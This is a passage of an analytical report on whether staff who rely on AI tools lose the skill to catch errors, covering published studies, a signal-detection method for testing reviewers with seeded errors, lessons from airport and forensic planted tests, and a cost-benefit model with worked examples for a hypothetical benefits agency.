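Adults can also retain some of the benefit of using AI for office work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. Immediately afterwards, the participants answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had used AI for the task did no worse than those who had not. Among people with less education, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard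 deviations, but this was only about a seventh of their advantage while using it.

When Cruces and colleagues looked at how people had worked, they found that heavy use of the assistant led to good answers on the main task whether or not people put in much effort themselves. On the questions without AI, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the main task.

David Autor and colleagues (2026) studied patent lawyers for three months and found that AI improved their drafts while they were using it. In a later task without AI, Yao reports, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the comparison group, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Juniors who had used AI also produced more good results and more poor ones than juniors who had not. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. An office that looks only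 at the average could therefore miss juniors who need help, which matters if it depends on a few of them to become its next senior reviewers.

Medical training also provides a little encouraging evidence. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those who learned without it. But they studied only six doctors, so differences in talent or supervision could easily explain the result.

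### Evidence over several years

Yao followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice records: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections.

Ordinary users who showed more of these signs improved more slowly. Those who were one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is roughly 6% of the average gain. The relationship was weaker and not significant among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among contestants who had started in the AI era, a shift towards the same pattern was associated with somewhat higher team scores in a contest without AI (p = 0.055).

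Yao interprets the results to mean that the contestants mostly used AI to support their practice, while many ordinary users let it replace practice. That fits the shorter experiments, but the measure is indirect, because someone who becomes a better programmer will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The data can't show that AI caused either pattern, though they cover years instead of minutes.

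### What separates learning from loss

People tend to learn when they do the difficult thinking themselves. Most of the evidence for this compares people who chose how to work, and keener people may have chosen the more demanding way. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is stronger because the researchers decided which students got an ordinary chatbot and which got hints. In a claims office, a reviewer who works out the payment before opening the AI's draft would be practising the skill that checking requires, while one who opens the draft first may only be judging whether it looks reasonable. Reviewers also need to have formed a view to notice that the AI disagrees with them, and Yao cites a 2023 study in which physicians reflected more critically when an AI disagreed with their own assessment.

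People learn from feedback on what they did. Chess players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, according to a study that Yao describes, and most of the gains went to weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to choose every move and soon found out which ones were mistakes. The call-centre agents described earlier could also see how customers reacted to a suggested reply. But a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no feedback, and a claims reviewer may never hear that an approval was wrong. People learn little about an AI's errors from years of using it if nobody tells them when they have missed one.

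The effect of experience is harder to predict. Senior lawyers gained when juniors did not, but in the call centre newer and less skilled agents gained most. This may be because a good reply to a customer is fairly easy to recognise and copy, while judging a patent draft takes legal knowledge that a junior may not have. Nobody has tested this directly, so an analyst should estimate the effect on juniors and seniors separately and not assume that either group is safe from skill loss.

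Different incentives may also help explain why the results disagree, although none of these researchers varied the incentives to find out. Shen and Tamkin paid their developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct test answers, which gave them a reason to learn. The programmers who qualified for elite contests knew they would have to compete without AI. Most workplaces that measure staff by the number of cases they close are more like Shen and Tamkin's experiment than the other two settings.

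Time may matter most for an economic case. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups of students the same time limit, and the groups spent about the same time learning. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. A business case usually assumes instead that the organisation will use the saved time for something else. The claims office's proposal counts the 18 minutes saved on each claim as its main benefit, so it can't also count them as time for learning. If the office wants staff to learn, it has to give up some of the saving.

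### Estimates by setting

Nearly all of these researchers tested whether people could do a task without AI. A claims office also needs to know whether its staff can catch the AI's mistakes, and that ability may change at a different rate. Shen and Tamkin came closest to measuring it, but they quizzed developers on finding errors in short pieces of code, not in work the assistant had produced for them. None of the researchers planted errors in an AI's output and tested the same reviewers again after months of use.

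An analyst should start with the row whose people, task and timescale are most like those in their own case. Averaging the rows would mix experienced doctors with schoolchildren, and three years of use with half an hour. Where a row compares two groups, the result for people who had used AI comes first.

| Source | People and task | Time from starting with AI to the unaided test | Result without AI | What the test measured |
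|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors, colonoscopy | Up to about 3 months | Found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% | Doing the task |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced doctors, colonoscopy | Several months | Found larger polyps in 27.2% of procedures, 28.3% before (not significant) | Doing the task |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Less experienced doctors, colonoscopy | Several months to over a year | 36.3%, 31.9% before (not significant after adjustment) | Doing the task |
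| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | Doctors at one hospital, colonoscopy | Up to 3 years | No decline | Doing the task |
| Autor and colleagues | Patent lawyers, drafting | About 3 months | Seniors better, juniors unchanged on average | Doing the task |
| Cruces and colleagues | Adults, business problem | Minutes | 0.17 standard deviations better for the less educated, no clear change for others | Explaining and recalling the problem |
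| Shen and Tamkin | Developers, new programming library | Within about an hour | 50% against 67% | Understanding code and finding errors in it |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Students, programming | 48 hours | 45% against 65% recalled a line accurately | Remembering their own work |
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students, mathematics | Same class session | Grades 17% lower with a standard chatbot, no such loss with hints | Doing the task |
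| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, new topic | 1 week | 3.9 points higher (p = 0.068) | Knowledge of the topic |
| Maier and colleagues | Students, programming, exams without AI | Mostly under 10 weeks | 0.06 standard deviations lower (not significant) | Doing the task |
| Yao | Competitive programmers outside the elite contests | Up to several years | Rating gains about 18 points smaller with more signs of AI use; the site did not enforce a ban on AI | Doing the task |

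## Testing whether staff can still catch errors without the AI

Since published studies seldom measure how well people catch an AI's mistakes, an organisation has to test its own staff. Gan and Gan propose a procedure built from standard detection tests, but they do not present it as validated. Airports and a forensic laboratory have planted test cases in real work for years, so there is some evidence on how well parts of the procedure work.

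Asking reviewers how well they are checking would be cheaper than testing them, but unreliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident even as they missed defects that gave no visible warning. Some made only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defects.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the claims office has added an automated checker that highlights passages in the AI's drafts that look wrong. The office wants to know what its reviewers would catch if the checker stopped working. It could find out in five steps:

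1. Name the error. "Bad decisions" is too broad to test, but "a payment that ignores an exclusion in the policy" is specific enough. The office should also state how quickly reviewers must catch the error and what information they would still have without the checker.
2. Collect drafts that the reviewers haven't seen and that experts have judged independently. If real errors are too rare, plant seeded errors in drafts that the experts have found to be correct. Leave plenty of other drafts clean.
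3. Have each reviewer check some drafts with the checker and some without it, chosen at random.
4. Count the clean drafts that reviewers query as well as the errors they miss. Record how long each check takes and what the reviewer thinks is wrong.
5. Repeat the test with new drafts after several months, and keep a record of how much unaided checking and training each reviewer has done in between.

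Seeded errors show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They reveal nothing about other kinds.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe how they plant errors for a commercial test of working with AI. They first instructed the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused, so they now use code to insert errors after it has written the draft. The errors are of two kinds common in machine-written summaries: claims that the source does not support and omissions of relevant information.

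Peh and colleagues also found that a current AI model corrected every error in a faulty draft, in every run, when it was also given the source. A reviewer who can paste the file into a chatbot may therefore pass without checking anything. For the unaided part of the test, the office has to remove access to all AI tools, including those on reviewers' phones.

### Why the detection rate alone misleads

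A reviewer who queried every draft would catch every error and be useless. The test therefore needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer queries, which is the detection rate for this test. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer queries. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

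The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.645 for 5%. Someone who queries faulty and correct drafts equally often can't tell the two apart and has a d' of zero.

Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors and queries 5% of correct drafts, while another catches 90% and queries 30%. The first has a d' of 2.49 and the second 1.81. The second reviewer catches more errors by being more suspicious, which leads to thousands of needless queries a year.

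This is d in the signal detection model used earlier, for which the claims office assumed a value of 3. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task.

Measuring d' helps explain why a detection rate has fallen. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 90% of errors and queried about 4.3% of correct drafts. If they later catch 80% and query only 1.5%, d' is still about 3. They can tell good drafts from bad as well as before, but they need stronger evidence before they query one. If they catch 80% and still query 4.3%, d' has fallen to 2.56, and they have become worse at telling good drafts from bad.

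A reviewer's d' can fall without any loss of skill. A reviewer with unchanged skill who approved half of all drafts unread would catch 45% of errors and query about 2.1% of correct drafts, giving a d' of 1.9. The office should therefore compare results from ordinary work with a test in which reviewers have to examine every draft.

Reviewers are more suspicious in a test that contains many errors than in ordinary work. In the model, their d' is the same in both, so the office can adjust the test result for the extra suspicion. If reviewers catch 95% of errors in the test and query 9% of correct drafts, d' is about 3. If they query only 1.5% of correct drafts in ordinary work, the same d' implies that they catch about 80% of errors. This estimate will still be too high if people look harder during a test.

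A perfect score makes z infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty cases, which turns 20 out of 20 into 97.6%. They apply the same correction to false alarms. Their test also includes true statements that look surprising, because clean cases that all look unsurprising would not show whether people can leave correct work alone.

### Separating the staff's contribution from the tool's

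Gan and Gan work through an example with a simulated organisation whose reviewers query 5% of correct work.

| | Errors caught | d' | d' squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Added by the checker | | | 6.25 |

The first d' is 0 + 1.645, because z is 0 at 50%. In this model, evidence from independent sources adds up when measured as d' squared, so the checker contributes 6.25 and the staff 2.71. Of the staff's share, people without training in the task could manage 0.25, a figure an office could measure by testing newcomers. The remaining 2.46 is the skill the organisation has to maintain.

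The office should also score the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's own squared score is 6.25, staff using it should reach 8.96. If they catch only 83% of errors with it, while still querying 5% of correct drafts, their squared score would be about 6.76, or 2.2 lower than it should be. Reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they should rely on their own judgment, or reviewers and checker may be finding the same errors. Some of the gap may also come from the checker giving only a pass or fail, which conveys less than a graded score.

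This arithmetic assumes that reviewers' impressions of good drafts vary as much as their impressions of bad ones. An analyst can check this by asking reviewers to rate how suspicious each draft looks, and can use a different index if the assumption fails.

### Estimating the retention rate

To estimate the retention rate, Gan and Gan use the squared score above the newcomers' level and assume that

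next score = q × current score + what practice and training add

where q is the retention rate. A period can be any length, such as three months. If reviewers do almost no unaided checking between two tests, the ratio of their scores gives q directly. Suppose they fall from 2.46 to 1.09 over five periods. They have kept 44%, so q is 0.44^(1/5), or about 85% a period.

Most reviewers will get some practice between tests, so the office needs to test them several times and regress each score on the previous score and the hours of practice and training in between. The coefficient on the previous score is the retention rate, and the other coefficients show how much an hour of each activity adds to the score. Random measurement error in the earlier scores makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test in half and using the score on one half as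 an instrumental variable for the score on the other.

This rate isn't interchangeable with the 30% to 50% a year suggested earlier for unused skills, because those figures concern gains from training measured on other scales. The scale affects the percentage, since a 10% fall in d' is a 19% fall in its square.

Small tests can't measure the decline precisely. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the simulated staff's d' has a standard error of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.16 to 2.13, so the staff might catch anywhere from 31% to 69% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Using 400 clean cases cuts the standard error to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and their rate is hard to estimate from only 100.

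In the simulation, staff who stop practising lose 0.37 from their squared score in the first period, but a single test measures that score with a standard error of about 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the organisation would need about 7,000 faulty and 7,000 clean cases in each round. If it waited five periods, the loss would grow to 1.37 and about 400 of each would be enough.

The claims office's dozen reviewers could check 400 faulty and 400 clean drafts if each reviewer took about 35 of each kind. At twelve minutes a draft, this would take each reviewer 14 hours. A round would therefore cost about £6,700 in staff time, plus the cost of preparing the cases. Two rounds would show that skill had declined, but q could still be anywhere from roughly 70% to 93% a period. An economic case should use that whole range until further rounds narrow it.

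### The reserve needed before retraining takes effect

Once the office has measured its reviewers' skill, it can compare the result with the skill it would need if the checker failed. To catch 90% of errors while querying 5% of correct drafts, reviewers need a d' of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Squaring that and subtracting the newcomers' 0.25 gives a required skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times that of the simulated staff.

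Meeting the target on the first day may not be enough, because skill can keep fading until new training takes effect. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts at 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, all of them too low. It has to start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

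In general, the starting skill must be the required level divided by q^(L − 1), where L is the number of periods before new training counts. For the 90% target, this raises the requirement from 8.31 to about 11.4. To catch 90% of errors three periods after the checker fails, reviewers would have to catch about 96% when it fails.

The office can estimate L from how long recent trainees took to become competent. This estimate is cautious because trainees can usually help before then. The reserve can be smaller if some trainees are due to finish training during the outage, if checking by hand restores reviewers' skill, or if the office can bring in qualified people or postpone decisions.

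Accepting more needless queries also reduces the reserve. Without the checker, the simulated staff catch 50.0% of errors if they query 5% of correct work and 78.9% if they query 20%. The skill needed to catch 90% falls from 8.31 to 4.26 when the query rate rises from 5% to 20%. At the claims office, the same increase would add about 280 queries in each week of an outage, which might be acceptable for a few weeks.

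### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have the largest published record of planted tests. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, they have to inspect the bag again with the planted image removed. A claims office that plants errors in live work should also have staff recheck each draft after the planted error is removed, because the draft may also contain a real one.

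*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew about the monitoring, but not which bags would contain a planted threat. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a low score has consequences for an individual, and reaching it took an average of 214 images per screener. The claims office's 35 faulty drafts per reviewer can therefore help measure the team's ability, but would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

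The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to find these items. But they found only 79% of them, lower than their hit rate on planted images. A score from seeded errors can therefore help track change but overstate how many real errors people catch.

Some planted images look artificial, such as when a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found that poorly aligned threats were easier to detect. They estimated that without this flaw, screeners would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, so it probably explains little of the gap between planted and real threats. Artificial-looking images were much more common among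 loose items in a tray than in packed bags. Similarly, an office might find that an error planted in a very short draft stands out.

Familiarity with the test is harder to rule out. The average score at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. As more people approached a perfect score, the airport needed about twice as many images to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. An office that reuses its seeded errors could likewise mistake memory for skill and conclude that oversight has not eroded.

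The airport's records don't allow anyone to calculate d', because the system kept only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as liquids. From the start, an office should record why a reviewer queried each draft.

### When staff recognise the test

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 study in which laboratories missed more real findings and reported more false ones on disguised samples than on declared tests.

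Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises tests as ordinary casework. A quality team outside the laboratory sections invents a suspect and an offence, packages the evidence as the police would and sends it through the normal intake. Between 2015 and 2018 the team submitted 973 cases, of which analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. The centre was still running the programme in 2025, according to its *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026). Routine disguised testing is therefore practical, at least for an organisation with staff to run it.

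Even disguised tests can make staff look better than they are if local managers run them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. Officials said screeners did worse than when local staff ran the tests. The agency suspected that local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports struggled to find people the screeners would not recognise. The claims office could avoid this by having someone outside the reviewers' team plant the errors.

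The same audit found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no planted-image results in 2013. Some had switched the images off because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. The agency later carried out GAO's recommendation to collect complete results, according to GAO. An office that upgrades its AI could similarly find that its tests don't work with the new system, just when it needs to measure again how well staff catch errors.

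Staff can also protect their scores by avoiding a decision. Undark (2026) quotes a paper on firearms examiners, who can avoid the risk of an error on a test by calling the evidence inconclusive. A claims reviewer could do the same by passing every difficult draft to a colleague, so the office should decide before the test whether a referral counts as a query.

### Unfamiliar work and silent failures

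Checkers may fail because the work has changed. If the insurer introduces a new kind of policy, its exclusions may be new to both the checker and the reviewers. A test that uses only familiar claims would then overstate what staff can catch. The office should include cases like those the checker would fail on, and score them separately.

The reviewers' judgement may also be less independent of the checker than it looks. If the reviewers and the checker rely on the same outdated policy manual, switching the checker off will not reveal the errors that the manual causes. Experts who judge the test cases should therefore work from the original policy documents.

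A loss of accuracy in the checker is harder to notice than a complete failure, because the checker may go on approving drafts as usual and give reviewers no reason to take extra care. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the checker regularly on new cases from current work, with seeded errors if necessary. A fall in its d' shows that it has lost accuracy even if nobody has reported a fault. The office should repeat this test whenever the supplier changes the model. If the score has dropped, the office can't assume that its reviewers caught the additional errors the checker missed, and it should re-examine a sample of the claims they approved since the last good result.

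## Putting the loss into the cost-benefit calculation

Test results change an economic case only when an analyst turns them into money and enters them in the right year. The full calculation compares using the AI with carrying on without it:

NPV = Σ [Sₜ − Aₜ − (Mₜ − M⁰ₜ) − Fₜ − Uₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ − V / (1 + r)ᵀ

The sum runs from year 1 to year T, the last year of the analysis, and r is the discount rate. The other letters stand for these amounts:

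- Sₜ: the value of the staff time saved in year t, after allowing for the time staff spend checking the AI's output
- Aₜ: the cost of the tool
- Mₜ and M⁰ₜ: the missed-error cost with the AI and without it
- Fₜ: the expected extra loss from periods when the AI fails
- Uₜ: the cost of keeping up reviewers' skill
- V: the value of the skill that staff have lost by the end of year T

Oversight erosion enters through the detection rate, Dₜ:

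Mₜ = items handled × error rate × (1 − Dₜ) × average harm per missed error

Dₜ = B + (D₁ − B) × qᵗ⁻¹

Here D₁ is the detection rate in the first year, B is the share of errors an unskilled person would catch, and q is the yearly retention rate. The tests in the previous section can supply all three, but they measure retention on the scale of d' squared, while this q applies to percentage points of detection, so an analyst with test results should predict each year's score and then convert it into a detection rate.

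Some of these terms can change sign. If staff learn from working with the AI, Dₜ rises over time and V becomes a gain.

Subtracting M⁰ₜ leaves only the change that the AI causes. Under the US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992), federal agencies count only the benefits and costs that a decision adds. The calculation excludes past spending on training, which is a sunk cost, but includes the errors that trained staff would catch in future.

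*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, has a place for two of the costs that business cases tend to omit. Analysts must include the maintenance costs needed to sustain a proposal's benefits, which would cover regular practice for reviewers. For a fixed-term IT contract, they should also consider the cost of moving to another system at the end, which is higher if staff can no longer do the work unaided.

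Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, argue in *When Not to Automate* that standard return-on-investment models for automation leave out these losses. They say such models cover cost per transaction, processing time and error rates. They propose scoring the missing risks instead of pricing them. Gan and Gan's similar criticism, mentioned earlier, comes from their account of this proposal, so it isn't independent confirmation. The proposal's examples are stylised job roles, which can't show how often real appraisals leave the loss out.

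Anyone judging an appraisal can check whether its detection rate changes from year to year. The equivalent in a health-economic evaluation of AI screening is an estimate of how well clinicians would perform without the software after years of using it. The Swedish mammography trial described earlier did not measure this.

### Counting each loss once

The terms overlap unless the analyst defines them carefully. The harm from a missed error often includes the staff time spent correcting it. An analyst who has already subtracted the complaints team's extra hours from the time saved should not count them again in the harm per error.

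Faults raise a similar problem. An error rate taken from a year in which the tool broke down already includes the errors from the breakdown. The analyst should either recalculate the rate without that period or leave those errors out of Fₜ.

A case that includes the cost of practice should also use the higher detection rate that practice produces. Otherwise it counts both the cost of practice and the losses that practice would have prevented. Automation bias needs no separate allowance if D₁ was measured with the tool running, because the measurement already reflects it.

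V should be the cost of restoring the skill or the cost of the extra errors staff would miss after year T, whichever is lower. If nobody will need the skill after year T, V is zero.

The UK government requires public-sector analysts to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, by adjusting their figures at the start. When analysts later add the cost of preventing a specific risk, they should reduce that general adjustment to match, so that they don't count the same risk twice.

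### A worked example

A hypothetical American benefits agency handles 100,000 applications a year, and an AI tool would save it $800,000 a year after the tool's cost. Two per cent of decisions are wrong with or without AI, and each missed error does $1,000 of harm on average.

Staff catch 80% of errors now and would continue to do so without the AI. An unskilled person would catch 50%. Once staff use the AI, their 30-point margin shrinks each year to 70% of its size the year before.

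| Year | Share of errors caught | Errors missed | Cost of erosion | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 400 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 2 | 71.0% | 580 | $180,000 | $620,000 |
| 3 | 64.7% | 706 | $306,000 | $494,000 |
| 4 | 60.3% | 794 | $394,200 | $405,800 |
| 5 | 57.2% | 856 | $455,940 | $344,060 |

At a discount rate of 5%, with amounts counted at the end of each year, the saving alone is worth about $3.46 million. Subtracting the cost of erosion leaves about $2.35 million. The tool still pays for itself, but the yearly gain falls by more than half, and reviewers would find nothing wrong at the end of the first year.

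The extra missed errors, discounted like the money, come to about 1,109. Dividing $3.46 million by that number shows that the tool breaks even if each missed error does about $3,120 of harm.

The example so far leaves out V. If the agency would have to spend $150,000 on retraining at the end of year five, the value falls by about another $118,000. If it would keep the tool without retraining, a longer horizon gives a better estimate. The UK government recommends ten years for most proposals other than buildings and infrastructure. Over ten years the tool is worth $6.18 million without erosion and $3.23 million with it, so erosion removes 48% of the value, compared with 32% over five years.

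The same method works when skill improves. If detection rose by one percentage point a year, the five-year value would be about $3.63 million.

### A more accurate AI

Suppose the AI also halves the error rate, to 1%. In the first year staff miss 200 errors, compared with 400 without AI. In year five they miss 428, so the erosion of their error-checking has cancelled the gain in quality.

Over the full five years, though, staff miss about 1,670 errors, compared with 2,000 without AI, and the tool is worth $3.77 million. An analyst who assumed steady detection would have forecast $4.33 million. Even $3.77 million may be too high, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, and the example still assumes they start by catching 80%.

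### A month when the AI goes wrong

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a fault that adds 1,500 errors in one month, nine times the usual monthly number. Staff who still caught 80% of errors would miss 300 of these. At the year-five rate of 57.2%, they would miss 642. Multiplying by the harm per missed error and the 10% chance gives an expected annual cost of $30,000 at the 80% rate and about $64,200 at the year-five rate.

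Erosion therefore adds about $34,200 to the expected cost of a fault by year five. The formula should include the whole $64,200, because the fault would not have happened without the AI. Adding such faults to the original example lowers its five-year value from $2.35 million to $2.14 million.

Staff might catch more errors than this suggests, because a burst of errors is easier to notice than errors spread out over time, or they might catch fewer if the fault produces a kind of error they have never seen.

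Faults and errors may also share a cause. Gan and Gan give the example of a system change that both disables the automated checker and introduces errors. An organisation that assumes errors are equally common whether or not the checker works will then maintain too little skill.

The benefit of keeping human skill depends on how long each outage lasts as well as on total downtime. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time. When outages come and go at random, the first unit of human skill has a discounted benefit of 2.46 in the model's units. When outages tend to persist, the benefit is 4.38 during an outage and 1.98 while the checker works. A supplier's promise of 99% availability is therefore not enough to estimate Fₜ.

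### When practice pays for itself

The agency could have staff handle 10% of applications without AI for $100,000 a year. If this raised the yearly retention rate from 70% to 85%, staff would catch 65.7% of errors in year five instead of 57.2%.

Over five years the practice costs about $433,000 in present value. It lets staff catch about 468 errors, discounted in the same way. The practice therefore pays only if each missed error does more than about $920 of harm. At $1,000 per error, it gains the agency only about $36,000.

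Practice looks worse than it is because its costs come before its benefits. The agency spends $100,000 in the first year and prevents no missed errors, because detection has not yet begun to fall. The total gain exceeds the total cost only in the fifth year, so a manager with a three-year budget would cancel the practice.

Other assumptions change the threshold considerably. Counting the possible fault lowers it to about $860, and leaving the fault out but extending the analysis to ten years lowers it to about $810. But if practice raised retention only to 80%, the threshold over five years would be about $1,470, and the agency would lose money on the programme. An organisation should test whether its practice works before paying for it indefinitely.

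### Discount rates in official guidance

The UK government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. University of York (2026) reported the change in November, after a review that one of its professors co-led, and said the government will revisit the rate every five years. Spreadsheet templates from earlier in 2026 may still use the old rate.

In the United States, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) withdrew the 2023 version of the federal rules and restored the 1992 version, which sets a base-case rate of 7% for public investments. OMB (2026) also publishes much lower rates, such as 1.3% for a five-year project, but agencies use these for leasing decisions and for cost-effectiveness analysis, which can compare the cost of different ways to achieve the same benefits. The benefits agency is weighing saved staff time against harm to applicants, so it should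 start from 7%.

All these rates exclude inflation. The analyst should therefore state savings and harms in constant prices, without adding expected pay rises that only keep up with inflation. A private company can choose its own rate but must also treat inflation consistently.

In the example, the choice of discount rate makes little difference. The five-year value is $2.47 million at 3% and $2.25 million at 7%, and the break-even harm moves only from about $3,070 to $3,180. The board would learn more from a better estimate of the harm.

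Harm to health may need a lower discount rate. The UK government's February 2026 edition set 1.5% for effects on life and health, and analysts should check whether the later changes to discounting affected that figure. Discounting the harm at 1.5% and the saving at 3% would lower the example's value from $2.47 million to $2.40 million.

NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, sets its own discount rate. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, one of the consortium's directors says the basis for that rate remains unclear. A hospital preparing a case for NICE should use the rate in NICE's methods guide and not assume that NICE has followed the Treasury.

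### Harms without a market price

Money paid to the wrong person is a poor measure of harm to society. If the benefits agency overpays an applicant by $5,000, the applicant gains what the agency loses. OMB excludes such transfers from the net present value, though it asks analysts to discuss who gains and who loses. The UK government lets analysts leave transfers out or enter them as a matching cost and benefit.

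The remainder is the real cost of the mistake, which might include staff time spent recovering the money, the applicant's hours on the phone and the debts of someone who went without a payment. A private insurer would still count an overpayment in full in its own accounts, so the analyst has to say whose losses the figure covers.

Some of these losses have no market price. OMB recommends estimating how much people would pay to avoid them, preferably from their behavior in real markets. When analysts can't estimate this, both governments want them to measure the loss in another unit where they can, such as the number of people who wait more than a month for a corrected decision. OMB also wants analysts to discount future effects, even those without a price.

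The agency can then use a break-even value in place of the missing price. Suppose it can price $400 of the harm from an average missed error, mainly in staff time and appeals. Counting only that amount, the tool is worth $3.02 million. The distress and hardship would have to add about $2,720 per error to bring that value to zero. The board may not know how to price a month without benefits for a family, but it can judge whether the distress and hardship from an average missed error are likely to exceed that amount.

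### Ranges and break-even values

An analyst who doesn't know the retention rate can still find out how much it matters. The table keeps the rest of the original example unchanged.

| Yearly retention rate | Five-year value at $1,000 of harm | Harm at which the value is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.46 million | None |
| 85% | $2.82 million | $5,410 |
| 70% | $2.35 million | $3,120 |
| 50% | $1.93 million | $2,260 |
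| 30% | $1.66 million | $1,930 |
| 0% | $1.44 million | $1,710 |

At $1,000 of harm, the tool beats working without AI even if staff lose their entire margin after the first year. The agency can therefore decide whether to adopt the tool without knowing the retention rate, but it needs an estimate of that rate to decide whether to pay for practice. Above about $1,710 of harm, whether the tool is worth having can depend on the retention rate.

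This reassurance depends on the assumption that detection never falls below 50%. A reviewer who trusts the AI may catch fewer errors than an untrained person who reads every file. If detection fell towards 20% rather than 50%, with the same 70% retention, erosion would cost twice as much and the tool would be worth $1.25 million.

The UK government calls break-even points "switching values" and expects analysts to calculate them at least for the option they recommend. They work well for one unknown at a time, but several moderate errors can combine. Consider these changes to the example:

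| Change | Five-year value |
|---|---|
| Saving 20% lower | $1.66 million |
| Harm of $2,000 per missed error | $1.25 million |
| Retention of 50% | $1.93 million |
| All of these | −$0.30 million |

None of these changes is extreme. Laboratory productivity trials tend to overstate the saving in real workplaces, and a retention rate of 50% is within the range suggested earlier for skills that staff stop using. A board that saw only the results of each change on its own might wrongly conclude that the case was safe.

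For expensive and risky proposals, the UK government suggests Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws a value for each unknown from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then see how often the tool loses money across those results. Related inputs should vary together. For example, an office under pressure to process more cases may save more time but also lose skill faster, and drawing the two values separately would miss that connection.

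### The value of waiting

Delay is worthwhile when an organisation could learn something that would change its decision and could not cheaply undo a mistake. If the harm is $1,000, nothing the benefits agency might learn about retention would make it reject the tool, so waiting would only postpone the savings.

Suppose instead that each missed error does $4,000 of harm, and that the agency thinks staff are equally likely to keep all their skill or only 70% of their margin each year. It could commit to the tool for five years whatever happens. It could run a small pilot for a year and adopt the tool for the remaining four years only if skill held up. Or it could adopt the tool everywhere, test staff at the end of the first year and drop the tool if their skill was eroding, which would cost $500,000 in rehiring and retraining.

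| Plan | Value if skill holds | Value if skill erodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for five years | $3.46 million | −$0.97 million | $1.25 million |
| Pilot first | $2.70 million | $0 | $1.35 million |
| Adopt, but go back if skill erodes | $3.46 million | $0.29 million | $1.87 million |

If the agency could not go back, the pilot would be the better choice if it cost less than about $106,000. But if the agency can go back for $500,000, deploying now is worth far more than waiting, because it collects the first year's saving whether or not it later goes back. Waiting is better only if going back costs more than $1.6 million.

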